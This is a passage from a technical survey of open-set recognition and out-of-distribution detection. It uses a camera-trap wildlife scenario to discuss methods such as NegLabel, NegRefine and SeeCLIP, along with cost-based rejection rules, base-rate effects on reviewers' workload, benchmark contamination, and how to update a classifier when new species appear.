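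These models are now old, and the test probably exaggerates their errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the pictures of 625 ImageNet classes by hand. For about 44% of the pictures, removing the original label leaves at least one correct name on the list, because the picture has several valid labels or the original was wrong. The 2024 test would have marked a model wrong for giving one of the remaining correct names.

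### Names that stand for "unknown"

One remedy is to add names that count as "unknown" when the model picks them. Miller and colleagues tried random strings such as "braxl". With 2,500 of them, ImageBind chose one of the strings for 54% of the pictures whose correct name was missing, but its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. If all mistakes count equally, adding the strings lowers the total error only when π is above about 13%, so it would help at the ecologists' 20% but not at 2%.

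Listing every noun in the dictionary does not solve the problem either. As Miller and colleagues added more real class names, the models became worse at identifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

NegLabel, a method that many later ones build on, takes words from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known names. It then computes

S = K / (K + N)

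where K is the sum of exp(cosine / 0.01) over the known names and N is the same sum over the other words. A low S means "unknown". If "wolf" is the only other word in the example above, S is 0.05.

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows that the choice of words can cause false rejections. A picture of a daisy had a cosine of 0.319 with "daisy", a known class, but 0.348 with "blue-eyed african daisy" and 0.342 with "african daisy", which were on the list of other words. These three names alone give an S of about 0.03, so the method rejects the daisy. Similarly, photographs of a "domestic dog" could match "german shepherd" better. Place names can cause the same error, as when a picture of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach".

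Many poor matches can also outweigh one good match, a problem that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*. If 10,000 other words each have a cosine 0.08 below that of the correct name, S is only 0.23.

NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of known classes. It also checks whether a combined text such as "bee and tickseed sunflower" fits a picture better than the flower's name alone. A better fit suggests that the picture shows a bee. Ansari and colleagues compared NegRefine with NegLabel, MCM and CLIPN. MCM uses only the names of known classes and rejects pictures when its confidence is low, while CLIPN trains an extra text encoder for negative texts. The table gives the percentage of unknown pictures that each method accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of known ones. NINCO is a set of pictures checked by hand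 to exclude ImageNet classes.

| Method | iNaturalist | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2 | 79.3 |
| CLIPN | 19.1 | 66.5 |
| NegLabel | 1.9 | 68.7 |
| NegRefine | 1.5 | 62.0 |

Extra words nearly solve the problem on iNaturalist, but on NINCO even the best method accepts most of the unknown pictures.

NegLabel chooses the words least similar to the names of the known classes, so with "domestic dog" as a known class it probably leaves out "wolf", the word the ecologists need most. Xu and colleagues compare words with pictures of the known classes instead of their names, and report an AUROC gain of 5.5 points on a benchmark where the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

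Other methods generate likely names. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) shows a multimodal model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, the name and a picture of each known class and asks it to name classes outside the list. For a domestic dog, these might include "wolf" and "jackal". *ANTS* (2025) does this only for the known classes that most resemble pictures already flagged as new, which reduces the number of generated names that fit known classes. An undescribed rodent species has no name to generate, but the broader name "rodent" might be enough to keep the classifier from labelling it a hare.

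Ecologists often know which species live in a region and can then write the list themselves. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* assumes in its main experiments that such a list exists for each camera. It uses the model from *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which can classify more than 800,000 species. If the regional list is complete, the wolf needs no "unknown" label, even though the source has no labelled wolves. Ecologists then need that label only for unexpected animals.

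### SeeCLIP and artificial near misses

SeeCLIP, the method by Wang and colleagues whose error bound appeared earlier, learns a text prompt for "unknown" instead of using hand-picked words. It trains on labelled pictures from several source domains and leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged.

For each known class, SeeCLIP learns to pick out four distinctive parts of the picture, such as a dog's ears, nose and mouth, and adds their features to the class name. The text for "unknown" contains learned features that do not belong to any class. One part of the training objective is meant to push this text away from pictures of known classes, while another keeps it close to the average of the known texts. The aim is for "unknown" to cover animals that are almost dogs, as well as objects that look nothing like dogs. (The published formula for the first part penalises low similarity, which would pull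 "unknown" towards the known pictures, so it is probably a misprint.)

SeeCLIP makes its artificial unknowns with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It adds a little random noise to the features of the distinctive parts and gives them to the generator with a prompt for "an unknown class" and a list of known classes to avoid. The resulting picture might have the outline of a dog but the wrong ears and muzzle. Such pictures provide the unknowns close to known classes that are missing from AOSR's evenly spread points.

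On five benchmarks, SeeCLIP had an average H-score of 95.7, compared with 70.9 for plain CLIP and 93.4 for ODG-CLIP, an earlier method that also generates unknowns. Wang and colleagues report a lead of about 5 points over ODG-CLIP, but their table gives its average as 90.8, which does not match its five scores. Those scores average 93.4, so the lead is 2.3 points.

Most of SeeCLIP's improvement over plain CLIP comes from the learned texts. On Office-Home, they raised the H-score from 63.6 to 93.8 on their own, and adding the generated images raised it to 99.0. The benchmarks contain mostly everyday objects, which were almost certainly in the pretraining data of both CLIP and the image generator. The results are therefore good evidence that SeeCLIP can reject objects familiar from pretraining that fall outside the known classes, but weaker evidence that it can reject something absent from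 that data, such as a rodent that has never been photographed.

### Multimodal models and "none of the above"

Kisel and colleagues gave several multimodal models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and found that the models sometimes answered with a name that was not on the list. Earlier studies had counted these answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead replaced each one with the most similar name on the list, which raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 52.8% to 62.8%.

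That makes sense when the right name is always on the list, but in the new region it would turn a correct "wolf" into "domestic dog". The ecologists should instead treat an answer outside the list as a possible new species, after checking that it isn't another name for a known one.

Offering "none of the above" is a more direct solution, but models may not choose it. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. The models seldom chose "none of the above" and were almost as confident in a wrong answer as they had been in the right one. Most did even worse when they had to say in their own words that no option was correct. When the question did not mention that possibility, nearly all models pointed out the problem in close to 0% of cases. The paper suggests that training on many multiple-choice questions may have taught models to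 always pick an option. Models might do the same with a list of ten species, although answering questions about a video differs from naming an animal.

Without the list, a model may also return the name of a species that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues prompted four multimodal models, small enough to run on a field device, for a scientific name without giving them any candidates, and between 6% and 10% of the responses were such names. An ecologist could mistake one for a discovery, so the software should check every answer against a taxonomic database, as Zhou and colleagues did.

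Their models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The larger Qwen models invented fewer names than the smaller ones, and Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is from 2024, so the best current models may do better on both tasks.

### Registering new concepts

Sometimes a system needs to do more than reject what it doesn't recognise. A personal assistant that sees its user's new puppy, for example, should remember the puppy and recognise it next time. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAME-O, an assistant that starts with no personal concepts and adds them during conversations.

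TAME-O can make two opposite mistakes. If it identifies the new puppy as an older dog, it stores facts about the puppy under the older dog's name, and later answers about the older dog may be wrong. If it fails to recognise the older dog, it creates a second record for the same animal, leaving both records incomplete. Hong and colleagues call this second mistake concept fission.

To avoid both, TAME-O keeps a record for each concept and timestamps every entry. When something appears in a conversation, TAME-O compares the picture and text with all its records, giving recent entries more weight because appearances can change, as a puppy's does. With a decay setting of 1 and ten entries in a record, the oldest entry counts about 0.4 times as much as the newest. The multimodal model then uses the closest records and the recent conversation to classify the concept as new or known. TAME-O also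 checks regularly for pairs of very similar records to merge.

A similar system for camera traps could create a record for the first wolf and add later wolves to it. Unknown recall would be too coarse a measure for such a system, because recall would not fall if the system split the wolves into five "new species".

### Are the benchmark unknowns really unknown?

Some pictures used as unknowns show known classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check of 400 pictures from each of several test sets that researchers use as unknowns for ImageNet. An ImageNet class appeared in 59.5% of the pictures from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures. For a third set, SUN, Ansari and colleagues themselves found 26.2%.

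A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore accept about 60% of the Places pictures. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, SUPREME accepts only 26.7%. If the checked sample is representative, SUPREME must reject more than half of the Places pictures that show known classes, and the benchmark counts those rejections as correct. One of Xu and colleagues' main results, a 3.5-point reduction in accepted unknowns, also uses this benchmark and is therefore hard to interpret. *COSTARR* (2025) leaves test sets out of its main results if more than 20% of their pictures show known classes.

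Pretraining raises a different objection, because a class missing from the list of known classes may still be common in the pretraining data. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that while the pretraining data for models such as CLIP are not public, nobody can assemble classes that are truly new to the models or evaluate the models fairly. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised images instead, such as tissue samples and satellite images.

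In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) abandon the idea of unseen classes for these models and instead test them on common objects that are in the background or have an unusual form. This changes the task, since a leopard half hidden in scrub still belongs to a known class.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, define an unknown input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user listed, regardless of what was in CLIP's pretraining data. This definition suits the ecologists' task, since they want the software to set aside every photograph that shows none of the ten species. They benefit if the software recognises wolves because its pretraining data included many pictures of them from the web.

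Pretraining matters when researchers use a benchmark score to predict recall in the new region, because recall depends on the mixture of unseen classes. If the classifier rejects 95% of animals from unseen classes that are common on the web and 60% of those from unseen classes that are rare there, its recall is 95% on a benchmark with only the common classes, but 77.5% in a region with equal numbers of animals from both groups.

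How familiar a class is also depends on the model. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 image-text models on 30,752 pictures of 553 unusual concepts, including fictional things and objects specific to one culture. They counted a picture as recognised if its similarity to the concept's name exceeded a threshold they set separately for each model. The models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the pictures. Newer models were not consistently better. Those released in 2022 averaged 73.6%, and those released in 2025 averaged 72.5%.

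A model that fails this test might still choose the right name from a list, because the test uses raw similarity. Miller and colleagues found that raw similarity separates errors from correct answers less well than measures that compare the names on the list. Even so, the wide range means the ecologists cannot assume a species is familiar to their model just because pictures of it exist online. Before relying on a measured recall, they could test their model on species about as rare on the web as the ones they expect to meet.

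## Consequences when new categories appear after deployment

Once the cameras are running, the software has to either keep the classifier's answer for each photograph or send it to an expert. The better choice depends on how likely the animal is to belong to a new category, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and how much time the expert has.

### A cost rule for rejection

Let p be the probability that a photograph shows an unseen species, and let m be the probability of the most likely known species, given that the animal is known. Confusing two known species costs 1, accepting a new animal as a known one costs a, and rejecting a known animal costs r. Correct answers cost nothing. Accepting the photograph then has an expected cost of p·a + (1 − p)(1 − m), and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·r. The classifier should reject when

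p · a + (1 − p)(1 − m) > (1 − p) · r

If a and r are both 1, this simplifies to p > (1 − p)·m. The classifier then predicts "unknown" whenever that label is more probable than any single known species, and this rule minimises the ordinary target risk.

Dividing by 1 − p shows how the novel share π affects the decision. By Bayes' rule, p/(1 − p) equals g · π/(1 − π), where g is how common such photographs are among new animals relative to known ones. The condition becomes

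(1 − m) + a · g · π/(1 − π) > r

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) proved in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that no other rule has a lower expected cost.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog-like animal with m = 0.9 and g = 0.5, and the ecologists have set a = 2 and r = 0.3. If π is 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.1 + 2 · 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.35, which is above r, so the software should send the picture to the expert. If π is 0.02, the left-hand side is only 0.12, and the software should accept "domestic dog", even though the photograph and the classifier are the same. Because π changes with the seasons, when a species moves in, and whenever the ecologists add a name to the list, a threshold that was right in spring may be wrong by autumn.

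The expert also spends time on photographs that do show new species. Franc and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the cost of a correct rejection from a. If that cost is also 0.3, a drops to 1.7 and the left-hand side to 0.31, so the dog-like animal becomes a borderline case.

The rule also rejects photographs that are merely hard to read. A blurred picture with m = 0.5 goes to the expert even if p is zero, because 1 − m is above 0.3. A score that measures only novelty misses such cases, and one that measures only confidence misses new species that look like one particular known species. Franc and colleagues compared these scores and a combination of them on synthetic data, requiring the classifier to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of new ones. Confidence alone could not meet the requirement. The error on accepted known inputs was 15.7% with g alone and 13.3% with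 g and confidence combined.

Many systems nevertheless reject on confidence alone. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) give an example of how this fails in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. If a photograph fits all ten known species equally well, m is 0.1 whether p is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on m can make the right decision in both cases.

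If the ecologists don't know π, they can set limits on the two error rates instead, as in the synthetic test. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule under such limits doesn't depend on π. The rule keeps its error rates when π changes, but the total loss from its mistakes still changes.

### Which decisions should a person check?

The same penalties for mistakes can help decide which of the classifier's answers to check first. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) presents MPRisk, a method that ranks the system's decisions by risk without changing them. An accepted input may belong to an unseen class or to a different known class, and a rejected input may belong to a known class. MPRisk estimates the probability of each mistake and adds up the probabilities, each with its own weight.

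Erlygin and colleagues tested MPRisk on nine benchmarks of faces, whales, voices and text. Their measure is 1 when the ranking puts all the errors first and 0 when it is no better than random. At one setting on a face benchmark, equal weights scored 0.44 and weights tuned on labelled validation data scored 0.83. If the estimated probabilities were accurate, equal weights would give the probability of an error, and tuning should have improved the score only slightly. The large gain suggests the estimates were poor, although the measure is based on the F1 score, which doesn't weigh all errors equally. MPRisk also assumes a novel share of 50% everywhere. Erlygin and colleagues say earlier work found the underlying probability model robust to this choice.

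Tuned weights can fail when the mix of errors changes. In one text benchmark, almost all the errors were false rejections, so tuning favoured detecting those. The tuned score found false rejections well (AUROC 0.90) but was much worse than chance at finding inputs from new categories that the system had accepted (0.20). If the ecologists tuned their ranking in a season with hardly any missed wolves, the ranking could put the next season's missed wolves at the bottom of the expert's list.

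### Base rates and the reviewer's workload

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when new species are rare. The ecologists' classifier labels 70% of new animals and 5% of known ones "unknown". If f is the false-rejection rate, the share of "unknown" labels that are right is

π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · f)

The table applies this to 10,000 photographs.

| Novel share, π | New animals flagged | Known animals flagged | Flags that are right | New animals missed |
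|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,400 | 400 | 78% | 600 |
| 0.05 | 350 | 475 | 42% | 150 |
| 0.01 | 70 | 495 | 12% | 30 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 500 | 1.4% | 3 |

From the first row to the third, the number of new animals falls by a factor of 20, but the number of photographs the expert reviews falls only from 1,800 to 565. At a minute per photograph, the expert spends about 1.3 minutes for each new animal found at π = 0.2, 8 minutes at 0.01, and more than an hour at 0.001.

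The share of accepted photographs that show known species rises from about 93% at π = 0.2 to 99.7% at π = 0.01. Someone who uses only the species counts will therefore see the system improve, while the expert sees it get worse.

Suppose the software also sends herders a message for every flag. At π = 0.01, about seven messages in eight are false alarms, and herders may well stop checking them. If they ignore half the messages, they learn of only 35% of the new animals, though the classifier's measured recall is still 70%.

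Higher recall would help little. Even if the threshold flagged every new animal, only 17% of its flags would be correct at π = 0.01. For half of them to be correct at the current recall, the false-rejection rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7%. The flags can still be worth reviewing when most are wrong. At π = 0.01, the threshold produces about seven false rejections for each new animal it catches, so using it is better than never rejecting if missing a new animal does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a known one.

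### Does a more accurate classifier detect more new classes?

Improving the ordinary classifier may be the easiest way to flag unseen classes more reliably. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) provide good support for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and the AUROC for detecting unseen ones. Across different network designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unseen classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

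Longer training, more varied image augmentation and other standard techniques improved a plain classifier, which detected new classes using its highest raw score. It matched or beat specialised methods and set new records on four of six benchmarks.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. More accurate models tend to be better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right, so low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. But calibration concerns inputs from the training distribution, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on the ten known species and still be confident that a wolf is a dog.

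Later work limits the finding. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 existing versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet, testing each with 21 detectors on eight test sets. Among models less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2% accuracy), detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). Over all models, the correlation was 0.04.

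The type of detector explains part of this. Confidence detectors tend to mistake misclassified known images for new ones. The standard softmax detector separated new images from correctly classified known images with an average AUROC of 90.7, but from misclassified known images with an average of only 67.7. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two, so ten more points of accuracy would raise it by about 2.3 points even if the model had learned nothing about new classes. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from inside the network, scored 89.7 on both groups, so higher accuracy alone would not raise its overall AUROC.

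Training methods that increase accuracy can disturb the patterns a detector relies on. Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), a method that trains on examples of outliers performed best on standard benchmarks but poorly on larger ones.

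Results from specific applications are also mixed. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compared two models that identify cattle by their muzzles. They were almost equally accurate on known animals, at 99.5% and 99.9%, but differed more when the threshold accepted only one unknown animal in 1,000, correctly identifying 93.6% and 96.1% of the known ones. Those thresholds were chosen using the test data, which a farm could not do. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the method that was best at detecting new attacks was less accurate on known ones than its competitors.

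The ecologists should therefore fix a poor classifier first. Once it reaches ordinary accuracy, they need to test separately how well their planned detector identifies unseen classes.

### Evidence from the field

The most relevant wildlife evidence comes from *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 38 methods in three regions. It trained classifiers on 2,497 moth species from north-eastern North America, 2,603 from western Europe and 636 from Central America, then added three kinds of unseen animals: moths recorded in or just around the region but missing from the training data, moths from Australia, and other insects and arachnids. The table gives the AUROC of the simplest method, which flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low.

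| Region | Local moths | Australian moths | Other insects and arachnids |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern North America | 86.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Western Europe | 86.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Central America | 86.7 | 88.0 | 89.0 |

Local species were the hardest to detect in every region, probably because they are more closely related to the known ones. They are also the best stand-ins for species nobody has described yet. A benchmark whose unknowns come from far away would overstate how well a detector finds new local species. *CUBE* (2026) treats insect recognition as a problem of fine boundaries, because an unknown local insect often has the same wing shape, texture and colours as a known one.

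Few methods improved on this baseline for local moths. The best result in Central America, 90.0, came from training with extra moth species as examples of unknowns. When Chen and colleagues replaced those moths with pictures of everyday objects, the AUROC for local moths fell by 4.8 points. The ecologists could similarly train with photographs of wild dogs and antelopes from other continents, which would probably help more than pictures of cars and furniture.

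Chen and colleagues also checked whether the detector relied on the background, as the scrub detector described earlier did. Masking out the moths lowered the AUROC from 80.0 to 46.6, slightly below chance, while masking the background lowered it only to 76.0.

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues used 197 images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 species missing from the training data. DNA evidence suggests that 59 of these are new to science. Because few taxonomists are available to check moths flagged as unknown, they set the threshold so that it flagged fewer than 5% of known moths. Methods that had done well on local moths in the main benchmark also tended to find more of the island's unknown species. This is encouraging, but the benchmark uses high-resolution images, and camera-trap pictures are often much worse.

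A detector that works well on mammals in one region can do worse in another. Huo and colleagues tested detectors on both African and Swedish wildlife data. PostMax had the best AUROC on the African data, 94.2, but fell to 80.6 on the Swedish data, while NNGuide rose from 92.9 to 97.8. SCALE had the best average rank in the ResNet-50 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, but scored 60.7 on African wildlife and 45.8 on Swedish wildlife. Choosing a detector by its rank on a general leaderboard could therefore leave the ecologists with one that is worse than guessing.

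Medical results can be much weaker. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trained a model on brain-activity recordings of three types of epileptic seizure at a time. Accuracy on the known types ranged from 55% to 74%. On unknown types, the better of two detectors had an AUROC of 0.64, and the softmax detector had 0.55, barely above chance. At a threshold that kept 95% of the model's accuracy, the better detector accepted 85% of the unknown seizures as known. Improving the classifier itself is most likely to help when accuracy on known types is this low.

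### When someone chooses the new class

Unlike animals walking past a camera, people who attack computer networks may study the detector. An attacker who can test different approaches will choose one that resembles normal activity, which makes average recall a poor guide to safety. If a detector catches 90% of one kind of attack and 40% of another, an attacker who knows this will use the second, and recall will be 40% however rare that kind was in the test data.

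Detectors are also weakest when unknown inputs have features similar to those of a known class. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how classifiers become overconfident on such inputs. Zhao and colleagues make small random changes to a trained network's parameters and measure how much its outputs vary. These measurements separate known from unknown inputs well when the classes are distinct, but they overlap when the classes do, so the method adds two more classifiers for the ambiguous cases. The earlier impossibility results apply directly here, since an attacker may be able to search for inputs of the kind that the detector accepts.

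Attacks are also rare compared with normal traffic, so even tiny false-positive rates matter. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* reports a false-positive rate of 0.53% and a recall of 93% for its method on known attacks, compared with 0.19% and 88% for one competing method. Suppose both kept those rates on a network with a million connections a day, 100 of them attacks. The first would catch about 93 attacks and raise 5,300 false alarms, while the second would catch 88 and raise 1,900. A small security team might well do better with the second.

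An attacker can also overload the reviewers. A system might receive 10,000 inputs a day and raise 565 flags, 70 of them for real attacks, as in the row for π = 0.01. If its staff can review 600 flags a day, they can check every flag. But if the attacker adds 5,400 strange but harmless inputs and the system flags them all, the staff can review only about a tenth of the flags. If they picked flags at random, they would find about 7 of the 70 attacks.

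Raising the threshold until only 600 flags remain could be worse, because the harmless inputs may be the strangest ones and would stay flagged, while attacks designed to look normal would drop out. The team can do better by grouping near-identical inputs, so that one review can settle hundreds of flags, and by limiting how much of the queue any one source can fill. It can also reserve some review time for a random sample of accepted inputs, so that a flood of flags cannot use up all of it.

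Automatic updating gives an attacker another way to manipulate the system. If the system estimates π from its own flags, a flood of flagged inputs raises the estimate and makes the cost rule reject more inputs. If it creates new classes from whatever appears often, an attacker could send many harmless examples, then add harmful ones once the system accepts the class. A person should therefore approve new classes and large threshold changes wherever someone might gain from manipulating them.

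### From rejected inputs to new classes

After the classifier rejects a photograph, an expert can identify it, or the software can store it until similar ones arrive. Grouping unlabelled inputs into possible new classes is called category discovery. If an expert confirms a group, the ecologists can name it, add it to the training data and retrain the classifier.

Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026) tested most of this cycle in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition*. Their device, an electronic nose, uses gas sensors to recognise plant diseases by smell. It accepts a known label only if three classifiers agree with enough confidence. Other samples go through a novelty test based on their distance from known classes in the network's feature space. Those that pass enter a quarantine buffer, and the system can create a new class from them once there is enough evidence.

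The distance test had an AUROC of 0.97 for diseases withheld from training, compared with 0.57 for softmax confidence. The system created a new class in 19 of 25 simulations, where it then recognised an average of 98.2% of further samples from that class. If the other six simulations are counted as zero, the average is about 75%. Requiring two novelty tests to agree reduced false alarms to below 1% but made the system miss more new samples.

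These numbers probably overstate how well the cycle would work on a new farm. The 330 readings for each class came from 15 jars and five cultures. Siwek and colleagues could not ensure that training and test readings came from different cultures, so the system may have partly learned to recognise particular cultures rather than the disease.

### Why a single pile makes updating harder

In the first season described earlier, 200 of every 1,000 photographs from the region showed new animals, 180 of them raccoon dogs and 20 of them wolves. The classifier rejected 90% of the raccoon dogs and 40% of the wolves, along with 5% of the known animals. The "unknown" pile therefore contains 162 raccoon dogs, 8 wolves and 40 known animals, but the software stores the same label for all 210.

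A program that sorts this pile into groups will easily find the raccoon dogs, but the eight wolves may be too few to form a group. Many of the known animals in the pile may be leopards in dry scrub, and because these look alike, the program could propose them as a new species. If the ecologists accept the proposal, leopards will have two labels, a mistake that Hong and colleagues call concept fission.

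A classifier with one "unknown" class can reject a clear picture of a wolf and a badly blurred picture of a leopard with equal confidence, because both may look nothing like the training data. Erlygin and colleagues try to separate such cases by treating "unknown" as a continuous range of possible identities. A clear picture matches a small part of that range, while a blurred one is compatible with much of it, which suggests that the rejection may be wrong. In most of their image tests, the extra term for this made almost no difference once they had tuned the other weights. It helped more on one voice benchmark, raising the ranking score from 0.82 to 0.89.

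A single label can still work well for training a detector. Chen and colleagues tried giving their extra moth species one shared "new" label and then a separate label for each species. Detection of local moths was 0.9 to 2.0 points better with the shared label in all three regions. Each result came from a single training run, so the difference may be chance, but separate labels brought no large gain. The ecologists can keep detailed labels in their records and merge them whenever a training method works better with one class.

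### Choosing what to label

Experts can label only a small share of the photographs. In active learning, the software picks the examples whose labels should improve the classifier most, often those the classifier is least sure about. The classifier tends to be unsure about new species too. At the usual rates, if ecologists who want more labelled leopards choose 100 photographs at random from the rejected pile, about 78 will show new species.

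In *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, Lyu and Beksi (2026) use two networks to choose which unlabelled inputs to label. The first gives each input an energy score, which should be low for known classes and high for unseen ones, and removes the inputs with high scores. The second picks the most informative of the rest. In tests on pictures and 3D shapes, this made better use of the labelling budget than earlier methods did.

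The filter may also remove unusual examples of known classes, such as leopards in scrub, which are the ones the classifier most needs to learn from. And the ecologists don't consider it a waste to label a photograph of a new species. They could divide the expert's time between improving the known classes and examining groups of likely new ones. Some time should also go to checking a random sample of accepted photographs, because these include any new animals that the classifier misclassified as known ones.

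In the example, 12 of the 20 wolves never reach the pile because the classifier accepts them as known animals, probably mostly as domestic dogs. The eight that do are likely to be the least dog-like. If the ecologists retrain on those eight and also reuse the classifier's accepted labels, the update will teach the model to label some wolves as wolves and the more dog-like ones as dogs. Checking accepted photographs is the only way to find this mistake before retraining.

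Rare species are also easy to overlook when testing an updated model. The main experiments in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* leave out species with fewer than ten samples in a time period, because that is too few to split between training and testing. A species that has just arrived will often fall below that limit, so the ecologists should report such species separately, even if there are too few samples for a precise error rate.

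### Thresholds after an update

Suppose the ecologists now add raccoon dogs to the list and the retrained classifier recognises them as well as any other known species. Only the 20 wolves are still new, so π falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If the classifier still rejects 40% of wolves and 5% of known animals, the figures for 1,000 photographs change as follows.

| | Before the update | After the update |
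|---|---|---|
| New animals | 200 | 20 |
| New animals flagged | 170 | 8 |
| Known animals flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Unknown recall | 85% | 40% |
| Flags that are right | 81% | 14% |

The classifier has improved, because it can now name raccoon dogs and is no worse at detecting wolves. But unknown recall has fallen by more than half, because raccoon dogs, the easy species, are no longer in the "unknown" class. A team that tracked only unknown recall might undo a useful update. Recall for each species would show that wolf detection had not changed.

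The old threshold is probably wrong as well. The factor π/(1 − π) in the cost rule has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.02, so rejecting a photograph at the same costs now requires a value of g about 12 times as high. The costs may have changed too. If raccoon dogs were harmless and the remaining new animals are wolves, the average cost of a miss is now higher, which supports a lower threshold for rejection.

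To reset the threshold, the ecologists need fresh estimates of π and both error rates. Expert labels for the rejected photographs show how many were flagged correctly, and a random sample of accepted photographs shows how many new animals the classifier missed. After the update, the 943 accepted photographs include 12 wolves, so a sample of 100 would contain only one or two. The ecologists would have to check nearly 800 to find about ten, and even then their estimate would be rough. Methods that estimate π from unlabelled photographs can add information, but they depend on the assumptions described earlier and tend to work poorly when new classes are this rare.

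### What to record

Much of this work is easier if the ecologists keep more than the label "unknown". For each photograph, the software should save the image, its features, the camera, the time, the most likely known species and the scores behind the decision. It should also record the model version, the list of species and the threshold, because these determine what "unknown" meant then.

The expert's answer also needs more detail, with labels such as "known species, poor image", "known species, unusual appearance", "identified species not on the list", "unidentified animal" and "no animal". Poor images may call for a better camera setting, while images of unusual-looking leopards belong in the next training set. Images of unidentified animals should stay in quarantine until more pictures arrive or a specialist can examine them.

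When the expert knows the species, the database should keep its name even if the current model labels it "unknown". The ecologists can then recalculate old error rates whenever the list changes and compare each model on the same animals. They should also record which photographs came from random checks and which from the rejected pile, since pooling the two would make new species seem far more common than they are.
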